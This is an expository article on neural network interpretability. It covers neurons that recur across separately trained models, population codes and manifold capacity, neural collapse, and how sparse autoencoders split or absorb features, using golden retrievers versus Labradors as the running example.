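If a certain kind of unit appears again and again in separately trained networks, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, published in June 2026, searched for such units in transformers for text and for images. It calls them Rosetta neurons and finds them as follows:

1. Run the same inputs through two models, using about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) or 50,000 images.
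2. Correlate the activations of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match.

The number of recurring units, R, grew with the total number of units, N, as R = cN^a, with exponents a between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones. Among language models from one family, pairs with 3,072 units per model shared 517 of them, or 17 per cent, while pairs with 98,304 per model shared 5,178, or 5 per cent. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. The trend was also absent when the researchers shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded.

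Recurring units also became more selective in larger models, while the others did not. For images, a language model judged each unit's selectivity from the 20 images that activated it most strongly. For text, the researchers measured whether a unit's output weights favour a small set of tokens. They treat both as indirect measures of whether a unit responds to a single feature, and neither tests whether a unit can tell similar classes apart.

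#### Sharing out a limited number of units

To explain these trends, the study models a network with more features to represent than units to represent them. It ranks the features by how much they help to lower the loss, and assumes that the feature at rank r has importance w_r proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. For each feature, an isolation score s_r compares the feature's share of the activity in its best unit with everything else mixed into that unit. The network then chooses the scores to maximise

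Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than cleaning up one that is already nearly clean. Under the constraint, total isolation can grow only in proportion to the number of units, with κ a constant.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so w_r/(1 + s_r) is constant. This gives

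s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. Here is an example with β = 2, in which the larger network has about four times as many units:

| Feature's rank | Isolation, smaller network (r₀ = 10) | Isolation, larger network (r₀ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 2 | 24 | 99 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Clean features recur because the same feature dominates a unit in both networks, while each network mixes the leftover features differently. In the model, two units with isolation 3 for the same feature have a correlation of 0.75, and two with isolation 99 have a correlation of 0.99. If a feature needs an isolation of at least 3 to produce a match, the smaller network has five recurring units and the larger one, with four times as many units, has ten. The matches already present in the smaller network also become cleaner in the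 larger one. In general, the number of matches grows as N^(1/β), so the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

The model accounts for both trends with few assumptions, but the exponents don't test it because β was not measured separately. The simulations confirm that the mathematics works when activations follow the model. The study leaves open whether gradient descent allocates units this way.

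If the model is right, a feature that separates two breeds should rank low, because it helps with few images. A small network would represent it only in units shared with other features, while a larger one might represent it in a dedicated unit. The results from language models are consistent with this, since the recurring units in larger models responded increasingly to specialised text such as code and mathematics.

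Recurring units also matter as a group. Deleting the 2,672 recurring units out of 36,864 in a language model made it much worse at predicting text. Deleting the same number of other units from the same layers did much less harm. This doesn't show that selectivity is the reason, since the recurring units may just carry the most useful features.

### The JavaScript unit

The same study used computer code for the closest test of the retriever problem in this literature. A JavaScript unit should respond to JavaScript functions regardless of what the functions do, and respond less to functions in PHP, another web language with similar syntax.

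The researchers took two units from one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, only one of which recurred in another model. A language model had read the 20 passages of general text that most activated each unit and labelled both sets as related to JavaScript. For each unit, the researchers then ranked every function in a collection covering six programming languages by the unit's mean activation, and took functions from the top until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6 per cent of the total.

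They compared each selection with the true labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter finds most of what it should and little else:

| Filter | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Non-recurring unit | 0.09 |
| Matching short strings of text to JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| Recurring unit | 0.98 |

The recurring unit responded to nearly all the JavaScript, including functions for different purposes, and to very little else. The non-recurring unit also responded to PHP and other web code, and did barely better than chance. The labels from the 20 strongest passages had not revealed this difference, which appeared only when the researchers tested the units on the whole class and on similar classes.

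This is strong evidence that one hidden unit can represent a whole class and exclude its neighbours, at least for code. But it comes from a single unit, which the researchers chose because it responded most strongly among the recurring units with that label. The score also averages over all the tokens in a function, so weak evidence from each token can add up. The task may be easier than telling breeds apart, since matching short strings already reached 0.83. The collection also leaves out TypeScript, which extends JavaScript and is much closer to it than PHP is.

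The filtering test does not show that Pythia needs this unit. The model named languages just as accurately when asked, but it may have used other units to do so. Deleting the unit and asking again would test whether the answers depend on it. If the answers stayed the same, that could be because other units carry the same information.

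## How populations of neurons separate similar classes

A layer can separate golden retrievers from Labradors perfectly even if none of its units can. Here are two imaginary hidden units, A and B, whose activations depend on both the breed and the direction the dog is facing:

| Image | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever facing left | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Retriever facing the camera | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
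| Retriever facing right | 9 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Labrador facing left | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Labrador facing the camera | 4 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Labrador facing right | 7 | 9 | −2 | 16 |

Unit A's responses range from 3 to 9 for retrievers and from 1 to 7 for Labradors, so no threshold on A sorts more than four of the six pictures correctly. Its d′ for the two breeds is only about 0.8, and B does no better. But A − B is 2 for every retriever and −2 for every Labrador, so a later unit with a weight of 1 on A and −1 on B would separate the breeds without error.

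A − B is also completely invariant to pose, because A and B both rise by 6 as the dog turns from left to right and the subtraction cancels the change. A readout (here, any weighted sum of a layer's activations) can therefore be invariant even when the units it combines are not. Someone who tested A and B separately would find little selectivity and no invariance, and might wrongly conclude that the layer can't tell the breeds apart.

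The difference A − B can separate the breeds even when the cancellation is inexact. Suppose moving closer to the dog multiplies both activations by a factor s, so that a retriever gives 2s and s while a Labrador gives s and 2s. A − B is then s for the retriever and −s for the Labrador. The size of the difference changes, but a threshold at zero still works at every distance. The selective IT neurons that Zhivago and Arun recorded behaved a little like this. Their firing rates changed with the size of a shape, but the ranking of shapes by firing rate mostly did not.

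### How many classes a layer can separate

In a layer with thousands of units, each image is a point whose coordinates are the units' activations. The points for all the images of one class form a cloud called a class manifold. In the example, the two breeds' manifolds are parallel diagonal lines in a two-dimensional space. A weighted sum with a threshold corresponds to a flat boundary, which in this case is a line between the two breeds' lines.

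*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* calculates how many manifolds a linear boundary can separate. The test is to assign P classes at random to two groups and look for a weighted sum of the units' responses that puts each whole class on the correct side. In a large layer of N units, such a sum almost always exists when P/N is below a critical value, called the capacity, and almost never exists above it.

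The capacity is 2 if every class has shrunk to a single point. At the other extreme, each class fills a flat space of D dimensions that extends without limit. The weights must then ignore all D directions in every class, which uses up PD of the N dimensions. The remaining N − PD dimensions have to separate P points, so

P = 2(N − PD), which gives P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

A layer of 4,096 units could separate 8,192 classes if each were a single point, but only about 390 if each varied without limit in ten directions. Real classes vary within limits, so the number a layer can separate falls between these two figures.

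Any N points in general position in an N-dimensional space can be separated however they are labelled. Fifty retriever photographs and fifty Labrador photographs make only 100 points, so a classifier trained on 4,096 units could separate them even if the labels were random. The classifier's success is therefore evidence about the layer only if it also succeeds on new photographs.

For manifolds of limited size, capacity depends mainly on their radius and dimension. The radius is roughly the distance from a class's centre to the points that determine where the boundary goes, relative to the distance between class centres. The dimension is the number of directions in which those points spread out. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes a trade-off between the two, in which capacity stays the same if the radius times the square root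 of the dimension stays the same. Capacity is also lower when the class centres are correlated, because centres that lie in similar directions are harder to put on opposite sides of a boundary.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured all of these in networks trained on ImageNet. For AlexNet, using the tenth of each class's images with the highest scores, they found:

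| | Pixels and early layers | Last feature layer |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | Above 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Dimension | Above 80 | About 20 |
| Radius × √dimension | About 12.5 | About 3.6 |

In the pixels, the classes were hardly easier to separate than random groups of images. By the last layers, their capacity was about ten times that of random groups. An untrained AlexNet showed very little of this improvement. Training also reduced the correlation between class centres, which persisted in the untrained network.

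Cohen and colleagues tested which change mattered most by replacing the manifolds with balls of the same radius and dimension. When the balls had the network's dimensions but kept the radius found in the pixels, they still reached 55 per cent of the full capacity in the last layers and 90 per cent in the early ones. Capacity improved much less when only the radius shrank. The network therefore increases capacity mostly by making each class vary in fewer directions.

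They also measured the effects of single operations. ReLUs usually reduced the radius and the correlation between centres but increased the dimension. Pooling reduced the radius and dimension but usually increased the correlation, perhaps because averaging over positions also blurs the differences between classes. Sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling tended to reduce all three.

These results are limited evidence about how well the network separates similar classes, such as retrievers and Labradors. Cohen and colleagues used sets of 50 ImageNet classes and grouped them at random, so the capacity mostly reflects pairs that are not alike. Two breeds could still overlap in a layer with high capacity. The full classes also had roughly 1,000 images each, far more than the validation set holds per class, so most of these images must have come from the training set, where the separation should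 be at its best.

### Keeping pose instead of discarding it

In the two-unit example, A + B gives the pose regardless of breed, so a later unit can still use the pose. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) call this arrangement factorisation and distinguish it from invariance. An invariant layer discards information such as pose, while a factorised layer keeps it in directions that don't interfere with those that carry the object's identity.

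Here are three ways in which a layer could represent a turning retriever, if Labradors facing the camera give A = 4 and B = 6:

| | Left | Camera | Right | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | Always 2 |
| Factorised | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 | Always 2 |
| Entangled | 8, 2 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 2, −2 |

In the last row, turning the dog to the right moves it to the same point as the Labrador, so no later layer could tell the two pictures apart. The other two layers are equally good for naming the breed, but only the factorised one could also help an animal or a robot work out which way the dog is about to run.

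In a factorised layer, a unit's response can vary with pose without doing harm, as long as other units vary in a way that lets the readout cancel the variation. The factorised layer would therefore score lower than the invariant one on a measure of single-unit invariance, even though it separates the breeds just as well and carries more information.

Some evidence suggests that the visual cortex keeps such information. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) extended the theory of capacity from classes to quantities such as size and position. They divide the quantity into levels, treat all the responses at one level as a manifold, and ask how many neurons a weighted sum needs to give the right value to within a chosen error. If each manifold is a single point and no error is allowed, the capacity is 1, half the capacity for sorting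 points into two groups. As with classes, a larger manifold radius or dimension lowers capacity.

They applied this to recordings from macaques that had looked at objects on varied backgrounds. They divided size, horizontal position and vertical position into five levels each, with 15 images per level. Reading out each of these quantities took fewer neurons in V4 than pixels in the image, and fewer still in IT. Yet IT neurons are more tolerant of changes in position than V4 neurons. Both findings can hold if the population carries position in directions that a readout for identity can ignore, although Slatton and colleagues did not test whether the directions are separate.

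Image classifiers may handle this differently. Cohen and colleagues found that the directions in which different classes vary became less aligned after the first layers. If "turning right" moves retrievers one way and lorries another, no single weighted sum can read out the pose of both. This is perhaps unsurprising in a network trained only to name objects, since naming them doesn't require such a sum.

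### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, a classifier's last hidden layer can lose nearly all variation within each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven sets of images, 480 networks in all, and kept going long after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. Four things happened together:

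1. The activations for all training images of a class converged on the class mean.
2. The class means became equally spaced and as far apart as possible.
3. The weights of each readout unit lined up with the mean of its class.
4. The network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

Under complete collapse with C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every angle is just over 90 degrees. This arrangement is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions in the layer. The golden retriever mean would be exactly as far from the Labrador mean as from the lorry mean. Papyan and colleagues conclude that no two classes would then be easier to confuse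 than any other two.

A fully collapsed network would solve the retriever problem for its training images, at least in the readout units. Each would give one value to every image of its class and one lower value to everything else. Yet the hidden units just below need not be tuned to classes at all. Here is a collapsed layer with three hidden units and four classes:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Retriever readout |
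|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Labrador | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tabby cat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All the classes are equally far apart. Each of the three hidden units responds identically to every member of a class, but it also responds equally to retrievers and one other class, which for unit 3 is lorries. The retriever readout distinguishes retrievers from the other classes by adding the three activations. Neural collapse determines the distances between classes but not which classes each unit responds to, so it is compatible with polysemantic units.

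Networks trained in the ordinary way may not fully reach this state. Papyan and colleagues trained theirs without data augmentation, the common practice of altering the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that strong augmentation often keeps a network from reaching the late phase of training, in which collapse occurs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also says that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. Collapse does not always improve accuracy, either. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell during the late phase for two of the three networks that Papyan and colleagues trained, from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent and from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent, and rose from 47.3 to 50.1 per cent for the third.

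### Does the resemblance between breeds survive?

Nobody seems to have measured how collapse affects two dog breeds specifically, but several experiments come close. *Hypernym Bias* compared the distances between ImageNet classes in a network's layers with their distances in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, so that two dog breeds are closer to each other than to a lorry. In the top layers, the correlation between the two sets of distances peaked at 0.6 around the middle of training and then began to fall, as the theory of collapse predicts.

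The same study also shows that the resemblance still matters after training, at least for new images. Its ResNet-50 named the right class for 79 per cent of validation images. It chose a class from the wrong broad group (animals, artefacts or everything else) for only 2.3 per cent of images. When the classes were sorted into three random groups of the same sizes, it chose the wrong group for 12.4 per cent. These two figures would be about the same if all pairs of classes were equally easy to confuse.

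Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, studied the small variation that remains after collapse. In one experiment, they randomly split each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Half the cats might be labelled "cat 1" and the other half "cat 2", although nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. Full collapse would put these two labels as far apart as cats and lorries. At the end of training, pairs from the same original class were still closer together than other pairs, though less so than earlier in training. Two halves of one class are an extreme case of similar classes, so the result suggests that a network trained to separate two similar breeds would still represent some of their resemblance.

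They also did the reverse and merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. The activations of a ResNet-18 collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers had a program find these smaller clusters without the original labels, then used them to train a linear classifier. The classifier identified the correct class for more than 93 per cent of test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained even after 1,000 epochs.

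However, the merged classes were mostly very different from each other. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though bicycles and motorcycles both stayed apart from buses and trains. Without separate labels, a network seems to preserve only the distinctions that are easy to see. A network trained with the single label "dog" might therefore keep dogs with pointed ears apart from spaniels but mix golden retrievers with Labradors.

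Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the training settings.

### New images and earlier layers

Collapse occurs mostly in training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) compared training and test images for several networks and five datasets. The spread within each class, relative to the spread between classes, became far smaller for training images than for test images, which never collapsed. Complete collapse on new images is impossible in practice, because even a network trained on ten photographs would have to place every new photograph at the right class mean.

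As Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test images spread out less within their classes and training images spread out slightly more, so the difference between the two shrank. A test photograph of a retriever swimming at dusk is likely to be far from the class mean if the training set had no similar photograph, even when the training retrievers have nearly merged into one point.

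Collapse can also remove distinctions that a later task needs. Hui and colleagues first trained networks to sort images into animals and objects, then trained them further to name eight specific classes. Networks that had collapsed more in the first stage did worse in the second. This fits the mixing of similar subclasses that Yang and colleagues saw.

Parker and Onal (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. The spread within classes shrank almost entirely in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. If this holds for dogs, a network first brings different views of a retriever closer together and goes on separating the breeds all the way to the output. But according to *Unpacking Softmax*, the middle layers of some designs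 collapse differently.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps the connections within the network for each class, layer by layer. Late in training, these maps became more varied within each class, even as the last layer's activations became less so. The maps for different classes also moved further apart, but did not become equally spaced. The study also reports a sharp late rise in "class-selective dead units", apparently units that become inactive for some classes but not others. Images of retrievers may therefore produce nearly the same last-layer activations after taking increasingly different routes through the network. Equal spacing may not be the best arrangement for every network, since *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites models in which arrangements with fewer dimensions do better.

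### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

If a layer's information lies in weighted sums of its neurons' activations, researchers need a way to find the useful sums. When they know what they are looking for, they can train a linear classifier on labelled images. They can also search without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, which represents the layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive for any given image.

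Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used a standard form. If a is the list of a layer's activations, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Wa + b) and â = Wᵀz

Here z is the list of feature activations and â is the attempt to rebuild a from them. Each feature has a direction in the layer's space, given by a row of W. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

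‖â − a‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises feature activity. Mao and colleagues used 16 times as many features as the layer had units and set α to 0.00086.

The two units at the start of this section show what such a description can do. Suppose the dictionary (the list of features) contains three directions: (1, 1) for pose, (1, 0) for retriever and (0, 1) for Labrador. The retriever facing the camera, with activations 6 and 4, is then 4 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0). The Labrador facing right, with 7 and 9, is 7 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1). Only two of the three features are active in each case. The retriever feature is 2 for all three retrievers and 0 for all three Labradors, though neither original unit came close to that. (To compute these values exactly, the first step needs different weights from the second. Some sparse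 autoencoders allow this, but Mao and colleagues used the same weights for both.)

In the pilot test described earlier, features from a sparse autoencoder were much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Mao and colleagues matched features to small regions of the human brain that responded to the same photographs. The features that best matched regions for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food were active for pictures of those things, but the researchers judged this only from the five images that most activated each feature.

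### When features split or stop responding

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its dictionary size and sparsity penalty, as well as on the network. Suppose every dog photograph produces an activation of 8 along a general "dog" direction and 6 along a direction specific to its breed, at right angles to the general one. If the dictionary has room for only one dog feature, a natural choice is the general direction. That feature responds at 8 to every dog, and the reconstructed activations omit the breed.

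A larger dictionary can give each breed its own feature, pointing along the combined direction. Its activation is √(8² + 6²) = 10, which reconstructs the dog's representation exactly. The general feature has split into a golden retriever feature, a Labrador feature and so on, but the network hasn't changed. We therefore can't conclude from the larger dictionary that the network has no general representation of dogs, or from the smaller one that it can't tell breeds apart.

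Something odder happens if there is room for the general dog feature and one breed. Two dictionaries rebuild a golden retriever perfectly:

| Second feature points along | Dog feature | Second feature | Penalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breed direction only | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| The combined direction | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A sparse autoencoder could represent a photograph of a golden retriever with separate "dog" and "golden retriever" features, or with a single "golden retriever" feature that also encodes "dog". Both rebuild the photograph equally well, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because it uses fewer active features. The "dog" feature then responds to Labradors, poodles and terriers but not to golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption. They have found it in sparse autoencoders for language models, along with feature splitting, in which a broad feature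 divides into narrower ones.

Absorption is a fault in the dictionary, although it looks like a failure of invariance. The layer's activation along the dog direction is still 8 for the golden retriever, and any later unit that reads that direction will respond normally. A linear classifier trained to detect dogs would probably reveal this, but the feature's top images would not, because they would all show dogs. A test of the feature should therefore include the class members that a more specific feature is most likely to have absorbed.

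### Is the single unit the right thing to explain?

Single units matter too, even though the examples in this section might suggest that only directions do. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the direction along a single unit isn't interchangeable with other directions. In a scene classifier, deleting a unit hurt performance on the worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction did. Some single units also distinguish a class on their own, like the JavaScript unit in Pythia.

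If a weighted sum of a layer's activations separates the breeds on new photographs, the layer contains the information needed to tell them apart. But there are infinitely many weighted sums, and the network may use a different one. To show that the network uses a particular direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the network's answers change, just as they do when they delete a unit.

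It is therefore better to explain the weighted sum that a later unit computes, which researchers can read from its weights. Sometimes nearly all the weight falls on one unit, and describing that unit's tuning is enough. In the two-unit example, the weight is split equally between A and B, and describing either one alone would not explain how the network tells a retriever from a Labrador in every pose. The network can do this because both units change by the same amount when the dog turns and by opposite amounts when the breed changes.
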